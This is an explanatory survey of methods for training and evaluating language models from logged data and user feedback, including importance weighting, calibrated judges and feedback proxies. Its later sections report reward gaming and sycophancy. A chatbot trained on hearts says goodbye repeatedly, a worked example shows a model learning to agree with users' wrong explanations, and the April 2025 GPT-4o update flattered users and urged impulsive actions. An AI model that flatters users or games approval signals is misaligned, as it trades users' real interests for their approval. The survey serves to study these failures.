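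The cumulative ratio also needs limits, but fixed limits would mostly affect the end of an answer. With a range of 0.5 to 5, the method clipped almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore widen the limits in proportion to √t on the logarithmic scale, which keeps the share of clipped tokens at around 5–10% throughout. Even these limits remove much of the correction when a model drifts steadily in one direction. If every token in a good 500-token answer has a ratio of 1.01, the cumulative ratio passes the upper limit, e^(0.05√t), after 25 tokens, and the other 475 add nothing to the update.

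The experiments used two Qwen3 models that solved mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. The models were trained on about 40,000 problems and tested on four recent competitions, with 32 attempts at each problem. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| GSPO | 47.7 | 55.5 |
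| Cumulative ratio, fixed limits | – | 55.7 |
| Cumulative ratio, widening limits | 51.4 | 58.8 |

With fixed limits, the larger model scored only 0.2 points above GSPO, so almost all of its gain came from the widening limits. Most of that gain came from one competition, AIME 2025, where the score rose from 55.5 to 65.0. On two of the four competitions, one of the older methods did better. The smaller model improved on all four.

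#### Selective importance sampling

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an idea from rejection sampling, which turns samples from one distribution into samples from another. At each position, the method finds the largest ratio M that any token could have, and accepts the logged token with probability r_t / M, where r_t is that token's own ratio. Accepted tokens follow the new model's distribution, so they get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their ordinary ratio as their weight. To save computation, the method searches for M only among the old model's ten most likely tokens.

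These weights change the gradient estimate, although the paper states that they don't. Suppose the old model gives two tokens equal probability and the new model gives them probabilities of .8 and .2. The ratios are 1.6 and .4, so M is 1.6. The test always accepts the first token, which therefore counts for .5 × 1 = .5 instead of .8. It accepts the second token a quarter of the time, so that token's average weight is .25 × 1 + .75 × .4 = .55, and it counts for .5 × .55 = .275 instead of .2. The first token therefore gets 65% of the total weight, compared with 50% without correction and 80% with full correction.

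This bias may still be worth accepting if it makes training more stable. Li and colleagues compared the importance weights on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, using average scores over four mathematics tests.

| Weight on each token | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 47.3 |
| Per-token ratio without limits | 48.1 |
| Per-token ratio, clipped (GRPO) | 49.1 |
| The same with a higher upper limit (DAPO) | 51.2 |
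| Length-normalised ratio (GSPO) | 52.4 |
| Truncated per-token ratio (CISPO) | 54.4 |
| Selective, rejected tokens without limits | 51.8 |
| Selective, rejected tokens clipped as in GRPO | 52.6 |
| Selective, rejected tokens clipped as in DAPO | 55.1 |

Leaving out the weights lowered the score by less than two points compared with GRPO, so there was little off-policy error to correct. The choice of limits mattered more. Selective sampling scored only 0.7 points above simple truncation, and the paper gives no error bars for these scores. Adding selective sampling to GRPO, DAPO or GSPO raised the average score in every comparison, by 1.1 to 6.4 points on mathematics and 0.6 to 3.1 points on questions that required searching.

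The paper also tested older data by reusing each batch of answers for 4, 8 or 16 updates. Accuracy fell as reuse increased, with or without selective sampling, but remained higher with it. Even the oldest answers in this test came from a model at most 16 updates behind.

### Data that is months old

A product log can be months old, and the model that produced its answers may differ from the new model in size, training data and instructions. GRPO's advantage estimate usually can't be computed from such a log, because it compares several answers to the same prompt and a product normally gives each user only one answer.

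If the log lacks propensities, recomputing them requires the old model, which may no longer exist. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists deleted model versions, closed APIs and hidden tokenizers among the obstacles. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and two models that split the same text differently have no token-by-token ratios. Their probabilities for the complete text may still be comparable.

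The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is also part of the policy. A team may rewrite it every week without changing the model, so the log must store the exact prompt used for each answer. Even with a correct record, the effective sample size may be too small. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports that changing only the system prompt of a Llama model reduced the effective sample size to 0.6% of 4,961 answers, or about 30.

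Many assistants also sample only from the most likely tokens. With top-p sampling at .9, for example, the system keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least .9 and gives the rest a probability of zero. The log then has no support for any answer that contains an excluded token. If the new model uses such a token once in every 1,000, 39% of its 500-token answers lie outside the log's support. Lawrence and colleagues trained a translation system from a log with no randomness, but they did not try to evaluate one from such a log.

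Truncated sampling also raises the probabilities of the tokens that remain. Suppose those tokens hold 99% of the probability at every step and the log records the probabilities from before truncation. Every ratio is then too large by a factor of 1/0.99, or about 1%, and the weight of a 500-token answer is too large by a factor of about 152.

A company that runs its own model can save the final probabilities, but one that rents a model may be unable to get the probabilities it needs. Importance weighting requires the new model's probability for text that the old model wrote. Landesberg and Narayan report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not provide this probability for their chat models. They found only one host of open models, Fireworks AI, that provided it reliably.

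### Generating new answers and calibrating a judge

A new chat model can be run cheaply on the logged prompts, whereas standard off-policy evaluation assumes that the new policy can't be run at all. Judging the quality of the new answers is the expensive part, and Landesberg and Narayan designed their method for this situation.

The study used 4,961 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Its four possible replacements were an identical copy with a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a model instructed to be unhelpful. The study treated GPT-5's grades of every answer as the ground truth.

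In the first test, which used importance weighting, the identical copy should have had a weight of 1 for every answer and an effective sample size of 100%, but the measured sample size was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that rounding differences and inconsistent results from the interface that supplied the probabilities caused the shortfall. Independent errors of about 5% per token would be enough to produce it over 500 tokens.

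| New model | Effective sample size | After smoothing the weights | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful model | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Smoothing the weights by making them depend on a judge's score for each answer raised the effective sample size above 80% but barely improved the rankings of models. Self-normalised IPS with the raw weights ordered 38% of model pairs correctly, and IPS with the smoothed weights ordered 47% correctly, while guessing would get 50%. An effective sample size near 100% means that the weights are almost equal, and equal weights give the old model's average score, whichever new model the team evaluates.

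The last column gives coverage, the share of logged answers that are typical of the new model, judged by the average probability it gives their tokens. Coverage was only 19% for the larger model. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on the log alone when coverage is below 70%, and only the identical copy reached that level.

Their alternative is the direct method applied to new answers:

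1. Each new model answers the logged prompts.
2. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scores every answer.
3. The team obtains trusted grades for a small share of the old model's answers and fits a curve that converts the judge's score into an expected grade. The curve can also use answer length, since judges tend to favour long answers.
4. The average converted score is the estimate of the new model's value.
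5. The team obtains 50 to 200 trusted grades for each new model's answers and checks whether the curve is still right on average.

Across all settings, this method put 94% of pairs in the right order. A doubly robust version that added the weighted log did no better. With 5,000 prompts and trusted grades for 5% of them, the accuracy was 99%. This cost about $4, plus the cost of the final check, instead of $55 for having GPT-5 grade everything.

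The uncalibrated judge already ranked 91% of pairs correctly, so calibration helped more with the size of the estimates than with their order. It cut the typical error from .083 to about .023 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value without calibration, but about 95% of them did once the estimates were calibrated and the intervals allowed for uncertainty in the curve. In the final check, the curve still fit three of the new models but overrated the unhelpful one by .31, so the method would correctly report no value for it.

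The study used GPT-5's grades as the trusted ones, so it shows that a cheap model can predict an expensive model's grades, but not whether it can predict users' satisfaction. A team could fit the curve to logged user outcomes instead, but the final check would then need outcomes for the new model's answers, so the team would have to show some of those answers to users.

### Weighting answers by similarity

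A judge may make different mistakes on the new model's answers than on the old model's. Suppose it overrates long answers by .30 and grades short ones correctly. If 20% of the old model's answers are long, the judge overrates that model by .06 on average. If 80% of the new model's answers are long, it overrates the new model by .24, so subtracting .06 from the new model's score still leaves it .18 too high.

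Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, adjust for this without using any token probabilities. They have human grades for the old model's answers and only a judge's scores for the new model's. Their estimate is

V = (average judge score of the new answers) + Σᵢ wᵢ (human gradeᵢ − judge scoreᵢ)

where the sum runs over the old answers. It has the form of a doubly robust estimate, but the weights come from the meaning of the text. An embedding model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. A technique called optimal transport then finds the weights that make the old answers resemble the new ones as closely as possible. Apart from some smoothing for speed, an old answer's weight is the share of new answers for which it is the nearest graded neighbour. In the example, long old answers would get about 80% of the weight, and the correction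 would come out near −.24.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on existing human comparisons. They defined a model's value as the share of comparisons it won against a pool of opponents. The judge combined several models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table shows the average absolute error over ten repetitions.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
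| IPS | .414 | .272 | .273 |
| Doubly robust | .088 | .065 | .125 |
| Unweighted correction | .086 | .075 | .139 |
| OTROPE | .049 | .010 | .103 |
| One large judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 | .153 | .228 | .159 |

Token probabilities were unavailable, so IPS and the doubly robust estimator both used a classifier's estimates of the importance ratios. Their results therefore don't show how well the two estimators would perform with recorded propensities. OTROPE's lead for Claude is uncertain because its errors there had a standard deviation of .077.

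The method assumes that the judge makes similar mistakes on texts with similar embeddings. This can fail because, as Liu and colleagues point out, an embedding may place two texts with opposite meanings close together when they differ only by a negation. OTROPE also covers only single answers, and it requires people to have graded some old answers that resemble the new ones.

### Simulating what happens next

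Logs are harder to reuse when an agent works in several steps, because the new agent's second action depends on the response to its first. If it clicks a link that the old agent never clicked, the log doesn't contain the page that would have appeared. Liu and colleagues train a world model, a simulator that learns from the log how an environment responds to actions. After each action by the new agent, the simulator produces a compact representation of the next observation, and a small adapter converts this into a form the agent can read. A separate part of the simulator predicts the reward. Averaging the predicted rewards over many simulated episodes gives an estimate of the new agent's average reward without deploying it.

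They tested it on question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. For each of several published agents, they made five versions that replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the actions with random ones. They ran all the versions in the real environments, then compared the versions' true order with the estimated one.

The rank correlation between the two orders averaged .82 over six set-ups, ranging from .67 to .90. Ordinary importance sampling averaged −.61, worse than a random order, even though it used the true token probabilities. The likelihood ratios of whole episodes spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The doubly robust estimator averaged −.15. Self-normalised importance sampling averaged .48, but it did better than the world model on the science tasks.

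These correlations are much less precise than they look, because five of the six set-ups compared only five versions. The 95% interval for the lowest correlation runs from −.91 to 1.00. Ordering versions of one agent by how randomly they act is also easier than choosing between two good agents. The most informative set-up pooled ten versions of two question-answering agents and found a correlation of .81, with an interval from .23 to 1.00. The method estimates how agents rank and has not been shown to predict their success rates. It also needs access to the new agent's internal representations, which closed models don't provide.

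### Reweighting the reward model's data

Importance weights can also correct the data used to train a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from an initial model π₁, and a reward model R learns to predict their choices. As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones people compared, so the reward model becomes less accurate, and its scores may keep rising while the answers get worse.

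Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the old comparisons to match the current policy π and retrain the reward model on them. If people preferred answer a to answer b, the weighted loss for that pair is

−w log σ(R(a) − R(b)), where w = [π(a) / π₁(a)] × [π(b) / π₁(b)]

Both answers respond to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. The method trains the policy until it stops improving, retrains the reward model with new weights, and repeats the cycle once or twice. It needs no new answers or human judgements. As with other reward models, the weights matter in theory only if the reward model can't represent people's true preferences everywhere. Ackermann and colleagues assume that it can't.

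Each weight covers two whole answers, so it is even noisier than a weight for one answer. With 500 tokens per answer and the same variation as in the first example, 10,000 comparisons would have an effective sample size of about 0.5. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power of 0.001. A weight of 145 becomes 1.005, and a weight of ten billion becomes only 1.023.

In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% with the full method, averaged over three runs. A larger reward model, rather than people, labelled the comparisons and judged the results. When GPT-4.1 nano was used for both instead, the share rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

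The weights probably explain little of this gain. The method also changes the KL penalty to keep the policy close to the version from the previous cycle instead of the initial model. In a separate single-run comparison, this change alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with two training stages and 71.7% with three. Because the version with only the new penalty kept the original reward model, the comparison doesn't show whether retraining the reward model with every weight set to 1 would have worked as well.

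## Turning chat logs into training signals for assistants

Few people rate an assistant's answers, but many react in other ways. They add a heart, ask for a change or rewrite the answer themselves. Before a team can train on these reactions, it has to convert them into training examples. Suppose someone asks the support assistant how to reset a password, gets three paragraphs, replies "just the steps, please" and then gets a short list. The exchange could become any of these:

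| Form | Training example |
|---|---|
| Reward | The question and the three paragraphs, with a low score |
| Preference pair | The question, with the list marked as better than the three paragraphs |
| Corrected answer | The question, with the list as the answer to imitate |

Each training method in this section relies on an assumption instead of the old model's propensities, mostly because chat logs don't contain them.

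### A heart as a reward

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can add to messages from Meta's chatbot. About one message in 1,000 gets a heart. They chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Thumbs-up ratings had a weaker link with retention.

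The training had four steps:

1. The team collected a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation and a label of 1 if the answer got a heart and 0 if not. It oversampled hearts so that they made up 10% of the examples.
2. A classifier with 8 billion parameters learned to predict the label. In later conversations, it would score a random answer with a heart above a random answer without one 85% of the time.
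3. The team combined this "Love" score with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both trained on expert annotators' judgements. Each had its own set of prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while Love had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.
4. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the best-scoring one. A KL penalty kept it close to the original model.

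Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures in the table come from offline tests.

| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

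An increase of 28% means 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Its 95% interval runs from 19% to 37%, and the interval for the smaller increase runs from 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the true intervals are probably wider and the smaller increase may not be significant.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, so only differences between its scores have a clear meaning. If the scores are on their original scale, a difference of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time.

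### Why the model kept saying goodbye

The most strongly optimised version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, for example to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues did not see this repetition in the moderate version, although in one sample it answered a greeting with a farewell. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. People give a heart only if they like the answer and bother to react, so a farewell may attract more hearts without making the answer any better.

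Meta's approach is the direct method, with the classifier as the reward model, so it depends on the classifier accurately scoring answers unlike those in the log. In an earlier check across ten versions of the chatbot, the average Love score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of .95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But Meta hadn't optimised any of those versions for hearts, so the check couldn't show how accurately the classifier would score answers written to do well on it. The log probably contained few farewells in reply to a greeting, so the classifier had little data on them.

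The classifier's average Love score rose from .022 to .026 to .029 across the three versions, and actual hearts rose in the same order. But the version with the most hearts was the least helpful, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't have solved the whole problem. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high Love score only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

### Proxies from the next message

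In an earlier Meta study, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried to measure message quality without feedback buttons. They used 3.1 million messages that the chatbot BlenderBot sent between August 2022 and January 2023. They judged each message by what the user did next, such as writing a long reply, and trained a separate classifier to predict each kind of reaction. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate messages, and a classifier picked one.

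Crowdworkers compared the chosen messages with BlenderBot's usual ones. The table's second column is the percentage of comparisons the chosen message won minus the percentage it lost. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level. The other columns give the percentage of messages that a language model judged to have each fault.

| What counted as a good message | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic |
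|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot's usual messages | – | 17.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| The user replied | −1.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| Reply of at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 13.0 |
| Reply of at least 20 words | +12.0* | 17.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| At least 5 words and not negative | +8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 14.5 |
| At least 5 words and positive | +6.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| At least 5 words and joyful | +9.5* | 8.5 | 6.0 | 12.0 |

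Choosing messages that were likely to get any reply brought no improvement and produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people write back when provoked. Aiming for long replies gave the best win rate but also made the chatbot less friendly, since angry replies can be long too. Aiming for joyful replies did almost as well and halved the share of controversial messages.

This method also relies on a classifier instead of propensities. But BlenderBot wrote all 20 candidates, so the classifier only had to score messages that the existing model might have sent. Meta's later method changed the model itself, which let its answers differ more from those in the log.

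### Reading the complaint

A language model can now score an assistant's answer by reading the user's reply. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) does this in two steps. A model first decides whether the reply is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort alone don't count. If the verdict is clear, the model gives the answer 100 points for being exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for missing one part of the request or 0 for wrong. Leaving the other answers unscored avoids false labels, but the scored answers may not be typical of the rest.

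Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested how useful such replies are for training. They used two public logs: WildChat, from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, from the model-comparison site Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini sorted the follow-up messages into six categories, which were praise, no feedback and four kinds of complaint. Users complained by repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for missing information.

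GPT-4o-mini's labels were noisy, matching the researchers' hand labels for only 49% of messages in 109 conversations. Praise was also a risky signal, because requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average and some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints.

One option is to pair the answers before and after a complaint and treat the later one as better. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states the underlying assumption that users' interventions make the next answer more satisfying on average. A pair can still be mislabeled if the model misunderstands the complaint, the user moves on to the next part of the task, or the user's goal changes. When Liu and colleagues showed a reward model the complaint along with both answers, it preferred the later answer in 58% of LMSYS cases and 74% of WildChat cases, so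 by that measure 42% and 26% of the pairs would be mislabeled.

Liu and colleagues trained on corrected answers instead. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers that had drawn complaints. For one version of the data, it was given only the original request; for the other, it was also given the old answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations from each version. The table shows the results of training on WildChat, as measured by MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

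| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Old answers, labelled as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

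Using the content of complaints gave the best MT-Bench scores but lowered WildBench scores compared with new answers written from the request alone. On LMSYS, it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again lowered both WildBench scores. Much of the improvement over the original models came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, which needs no feedback.

Liu and colleagues suggest that users state clearly what they want in WildBench requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. The password example shows how this could happen. The user asked for "just the steps" only after seeing the long answer. A model trained to give the list in response to the original question learns to treat one person's preference as part of everyone's request. Training on such corrections assumes that others who ask the same question would want the same change.

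### Corrections that a judge overlooks

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that studies such as Liu and colleagues' underestimate the value of feedback because of how they measure improvement. They inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. Two models then revised the answers, with or without simulated feedback that explained how to fix the error. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints.

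| Model and test | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

A stronger Gemini model then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. For the inserted errors, it preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revision without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. For real complaints, the figure was 34%. Revisions without feedback more often changed the style than the content, and the judge seemed to favor stylistic changes. It was also more likely to overlook errors that a model of similar ability had failed to fix by itself.

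The evidence from inserted errors is stronger because the correct answer was known. For real complaints, the grader checked whether a revision did what the user had asked, which favours a revision written with that request in view. The grader also agreed much less with a human annotator on real complaints (a kappa of .24, versus .81 for inserted errors; 1 is perfect agreement).

This bias may explain why, on LMSYS, Liu and colleagues' reward model preferred answers written with the complaint over answers written from scratch in only 19% of cases, or 48% when its input included the complaint. The bias doesn't easily explain the training results, because scores from the same GPT-4 judge rose on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench.

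Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training and tested whether feedback helps repair the answer it refers to, while Liu and colleagues tested whether training on feedback helps a model answer other people's requests. The newer study also removed personal preferences, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe, and judged that only 47.9% of the real feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. Filtering training data this way might reduce the harm on WildBench, but neither study tested that.

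### Learning from a reply token by token

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid writing a corrected answer. Their method measures how the user's reply, o, changes the model's probability for each token of the original answer:

A_t = log π(y_t | x, o, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "Yes, water is wet", and complains. If the complaint lowers the model's probability for "water" from .40 to .02, the token's advantage A_t is log(.02 / .40), or about −3, and training makes "water" less likely. An unrelated reply hardly changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on training.

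Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 14.0 to 15.5 on the difficult prompts in ArenaHard. With randomly chosen conversations, the scores were 50.7 and 13.4, so selecting the data mattered. Imitating the logged answers, some of which older and weaker models had written, cut a smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

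According to the paper, an unbiased off-policy update would need the token probabilities of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models that generated the answers. The log doesn't include these probabilities, so the method treats the logged answers as if the model being trained had generated them. This assumes that corrections to the older models' mistakes also help with the new model's mistakes. In preliminary experiments, estimating the missing probabilities made no meaningful difference.

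### The user's own version

Users who edit an answer show what they wanted rather than describing it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to train a code completion model at Tencent Cloud. When the editor requests a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks the code that the developer types or accepts from suggestions between these two blocks. Once the developer changes either block or moves to another file, the system saves the code between them as the correct answer.

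This code often runs longer than a single suggestion should, so a language model shortens it to one logical unit. Another model removes faulty code, passwords and cases where it is unclear whether any suggestion was needed. The completion model then learns to produce the remaining answers through ordinary fine-tuning. Some of these answers are empty, which teaches the model when to make no suggestion. With 50,000 examples, the best mix had one empty answer for every ten that contained code.

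Over five months of improvements to this process, developers' acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the share of their code that came from the model rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 25.0% for the original model and 37.6% for the Echo model. Shorter suggestions are easier to accept, but they probably don't explain the whole gain, because the model's share of the code also rose. The internal figures compare different months, so other changes to the product could have contributed.

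Echo uses no propensities because it imitates the developer's final code instead of rewarding the old model's suggestion. But the old model still influences that code, since accepted suggestions become part of it. Echo also assumes that whatever code the developer left in place is right, though Dong and colleagues warn that this code may be a quick workaround.

Echo's more favourable results are plausible because a developer's edit is a complete answer, and the surrounding code determines much of what that answer should be. Chat users rarely write out the answer they wanted. Their complaints often only hint at it and may ask for something that wasn't in the original request. Many chat questions also have no single correct answer.

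### Correcting for who responds

All these signals come from people who chose to react. In the earlier example, 2% of the 600 satisfied users and 10% of the 400 dissatisfied ones left a rating, which gave 12 good ratings and 40 bad ones. If the team knows these response rates, it can weight each rating by one over the probability that such a user responds:

12 / .02 = 600 satisfied users, and 40 / .10 = 400 dissatisfied users

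The estimate is then 60%, the true rate, instead of 23%. It is also noisier, because the 12 good ratings count 50 times each and the 52 ratings have an effective sample size of only 29.

The difficulty is that the log doesn't reveal the response rates. Each row of this table would produce the same 12 good and 40 bad ratings from 1,000 users:

| Truly satisfied | Response rate if satisfied | Response rate if dissatisfied |
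|---|---|---|
| 23% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 60% | 2% | 10% |
| 80% | 1.5% | 20% |

A survey answered by nearly everyone in a random sample of users would show which row is right, while more ratings of the same kind wouldn't.

Weighting feedback by topic is relatively easy because the log shows how often users respond on each topic. It works if satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated this case, and the weighted estimate was within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, the raw average was 26% and the topic-weighted estimate was 38%, compared with a true quality of 62%. Adding rough assumptions about how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users respond raised the estimate to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

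Morandi and Viswanathan's method needs the ratio of the two response rates, which is 1, 5 or 13 depending on the row of the table. An operator can't tell from the log which of these applies, because the log gives only the ratio of bad ratings to good ones, which is 3.3 in all three rows. This is a problem for their claim that an operator can read the necessary facts from any feedback channel.

The same problem affects signals that are only positive, such as copying an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoy it. Suppose a conversational reply satisfies 90% of users, and 10% of those satisfied users copy it. If a user doesn't copy the reply, there is still an 89% chance that they liked it ((.90 × .90) / (1 −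 .09)), so treating the reply as a failure would usually be wrong.

The method estimates satisfaction and the tendency to copy separately, and uses the resulting probabilities as training labels. For example, if 90% of users are satisfied and 10% of those, but no one else, copy the reply, then a user who doesn't copy it has an 89% chance of being satisfied. The method is unbiased if these probabilities are right. But the log shows only that 9% of users copied, and the same 9% would result if 45% were satisfied and 20% of those copied. The experiments simulated the copying from datasets with known preferences, so they don't show how well the method separates satisfaction from the tendency to copy in a real log.

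Very active users can also dominate a log. *InitGen* (2026), which describes a system that suggests ways to start a conversation with an assistant, reports that weighting records by user activity reduced this imbalance and improved results.

A team can correct for the old model's choices and for missing ratings at the same time. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this with a health coach that seven students had used. They avoided the huge weights of whole written answers by treating only two choices as the action: which tool to use, if any, and whether to answer concisely or in detail. Their estimate of user satisfaction is

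V = (1/T) Σ [r̂(x, π) + (m / ρ) w (r − r̂(x, a))]

Here T is the number of turns, r̂(x, π) is the predicted rating under the new policy, m is 1 if the user rated the turn and 0 otherwise, ρ is the estimated probability of a rating, and w is the usual importance weight. If w is 4 and users rate 80% of such turns, each rating counts 4 / 0.8 = 5 times.

The log held 280 ratings from 350 turns. Always using a tool had the highest estimated overall reward, which combined ratings with the tools' success, but it appeared to make one group of users much less satisfied. That finding is only a reason to investigate further, because the study divided just seven students into four groups. Ozolcer and Bae had to estimate both probabilities from recorded features, so the correction fails if satisfaction affects who leaves a rating in ways those features don't capture.

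Reweighting the log cannot account for people whose reactions never reach it, such as those who opt out of having their chats used for training. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users opt out, and 60% of the other 800 are satisfied, as measured after a perfect correction. The rate for all 1,000 could then be anywhere from 48%, if none of the missing 200 are satisfied, to 68%, if all of them are.

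## How training on user feedback makes assistants worse

Suppose a team has solved every problem described so far: it recorded the right propensities, its old model tried every answer often enough, and every user left a rating. Its estimate of a new model's approval rate would be right on average, but could still favour a harmful model, because people sometimes approve of answers that do them no good.

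### A perfect correction of the wrong reward

Let q(x, a) be the chance that a user approves of answer a to question x, and b(x, a) the chance that the answer helps. Importance weighting recovers the average of q under the new policy π. That average differs from the average benefit by

Σₓ Pr(x) Σₐ π(a | x) [q(x, a) − b(x, a)]

This formula contains neither the logging policy nor the number of records, so better weights and more data can't close the gap.

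Suppose users of the support assistant often propose a wrong explanation for their problem. The old assistant agrees with half of these users and corrects the other half. Users approve 80% of the time when it agrees and 60% when it corrects them. But agreeing solves the problem 30% of the time, and correcting solves it 70% of the time.

| Policy | Share of answers that agree | Approval | Problems solved |
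|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 50% | .70 | .50 |
| Fine-tuned on approved answers | 57% | .71 | .47 |
| Trained with correct importance weights | 100% | .80 | .30 |

The weighted method does the most damage because it is the best at maximising approval, while fine-tuning stays close to the old assistant.

If the log also recorded whether each problem was solved, the same weights would give the correct values for the two behaviours, .30 and .70. The team therefore needs a reward that measures benefit instead of approval, but benefit is usually harder to observe. Meta's chatbot, which said goodbye more often when trained to earn hearts, was a mild example of the gap between approval and benefit.

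### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the positive results, and it released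 the model.

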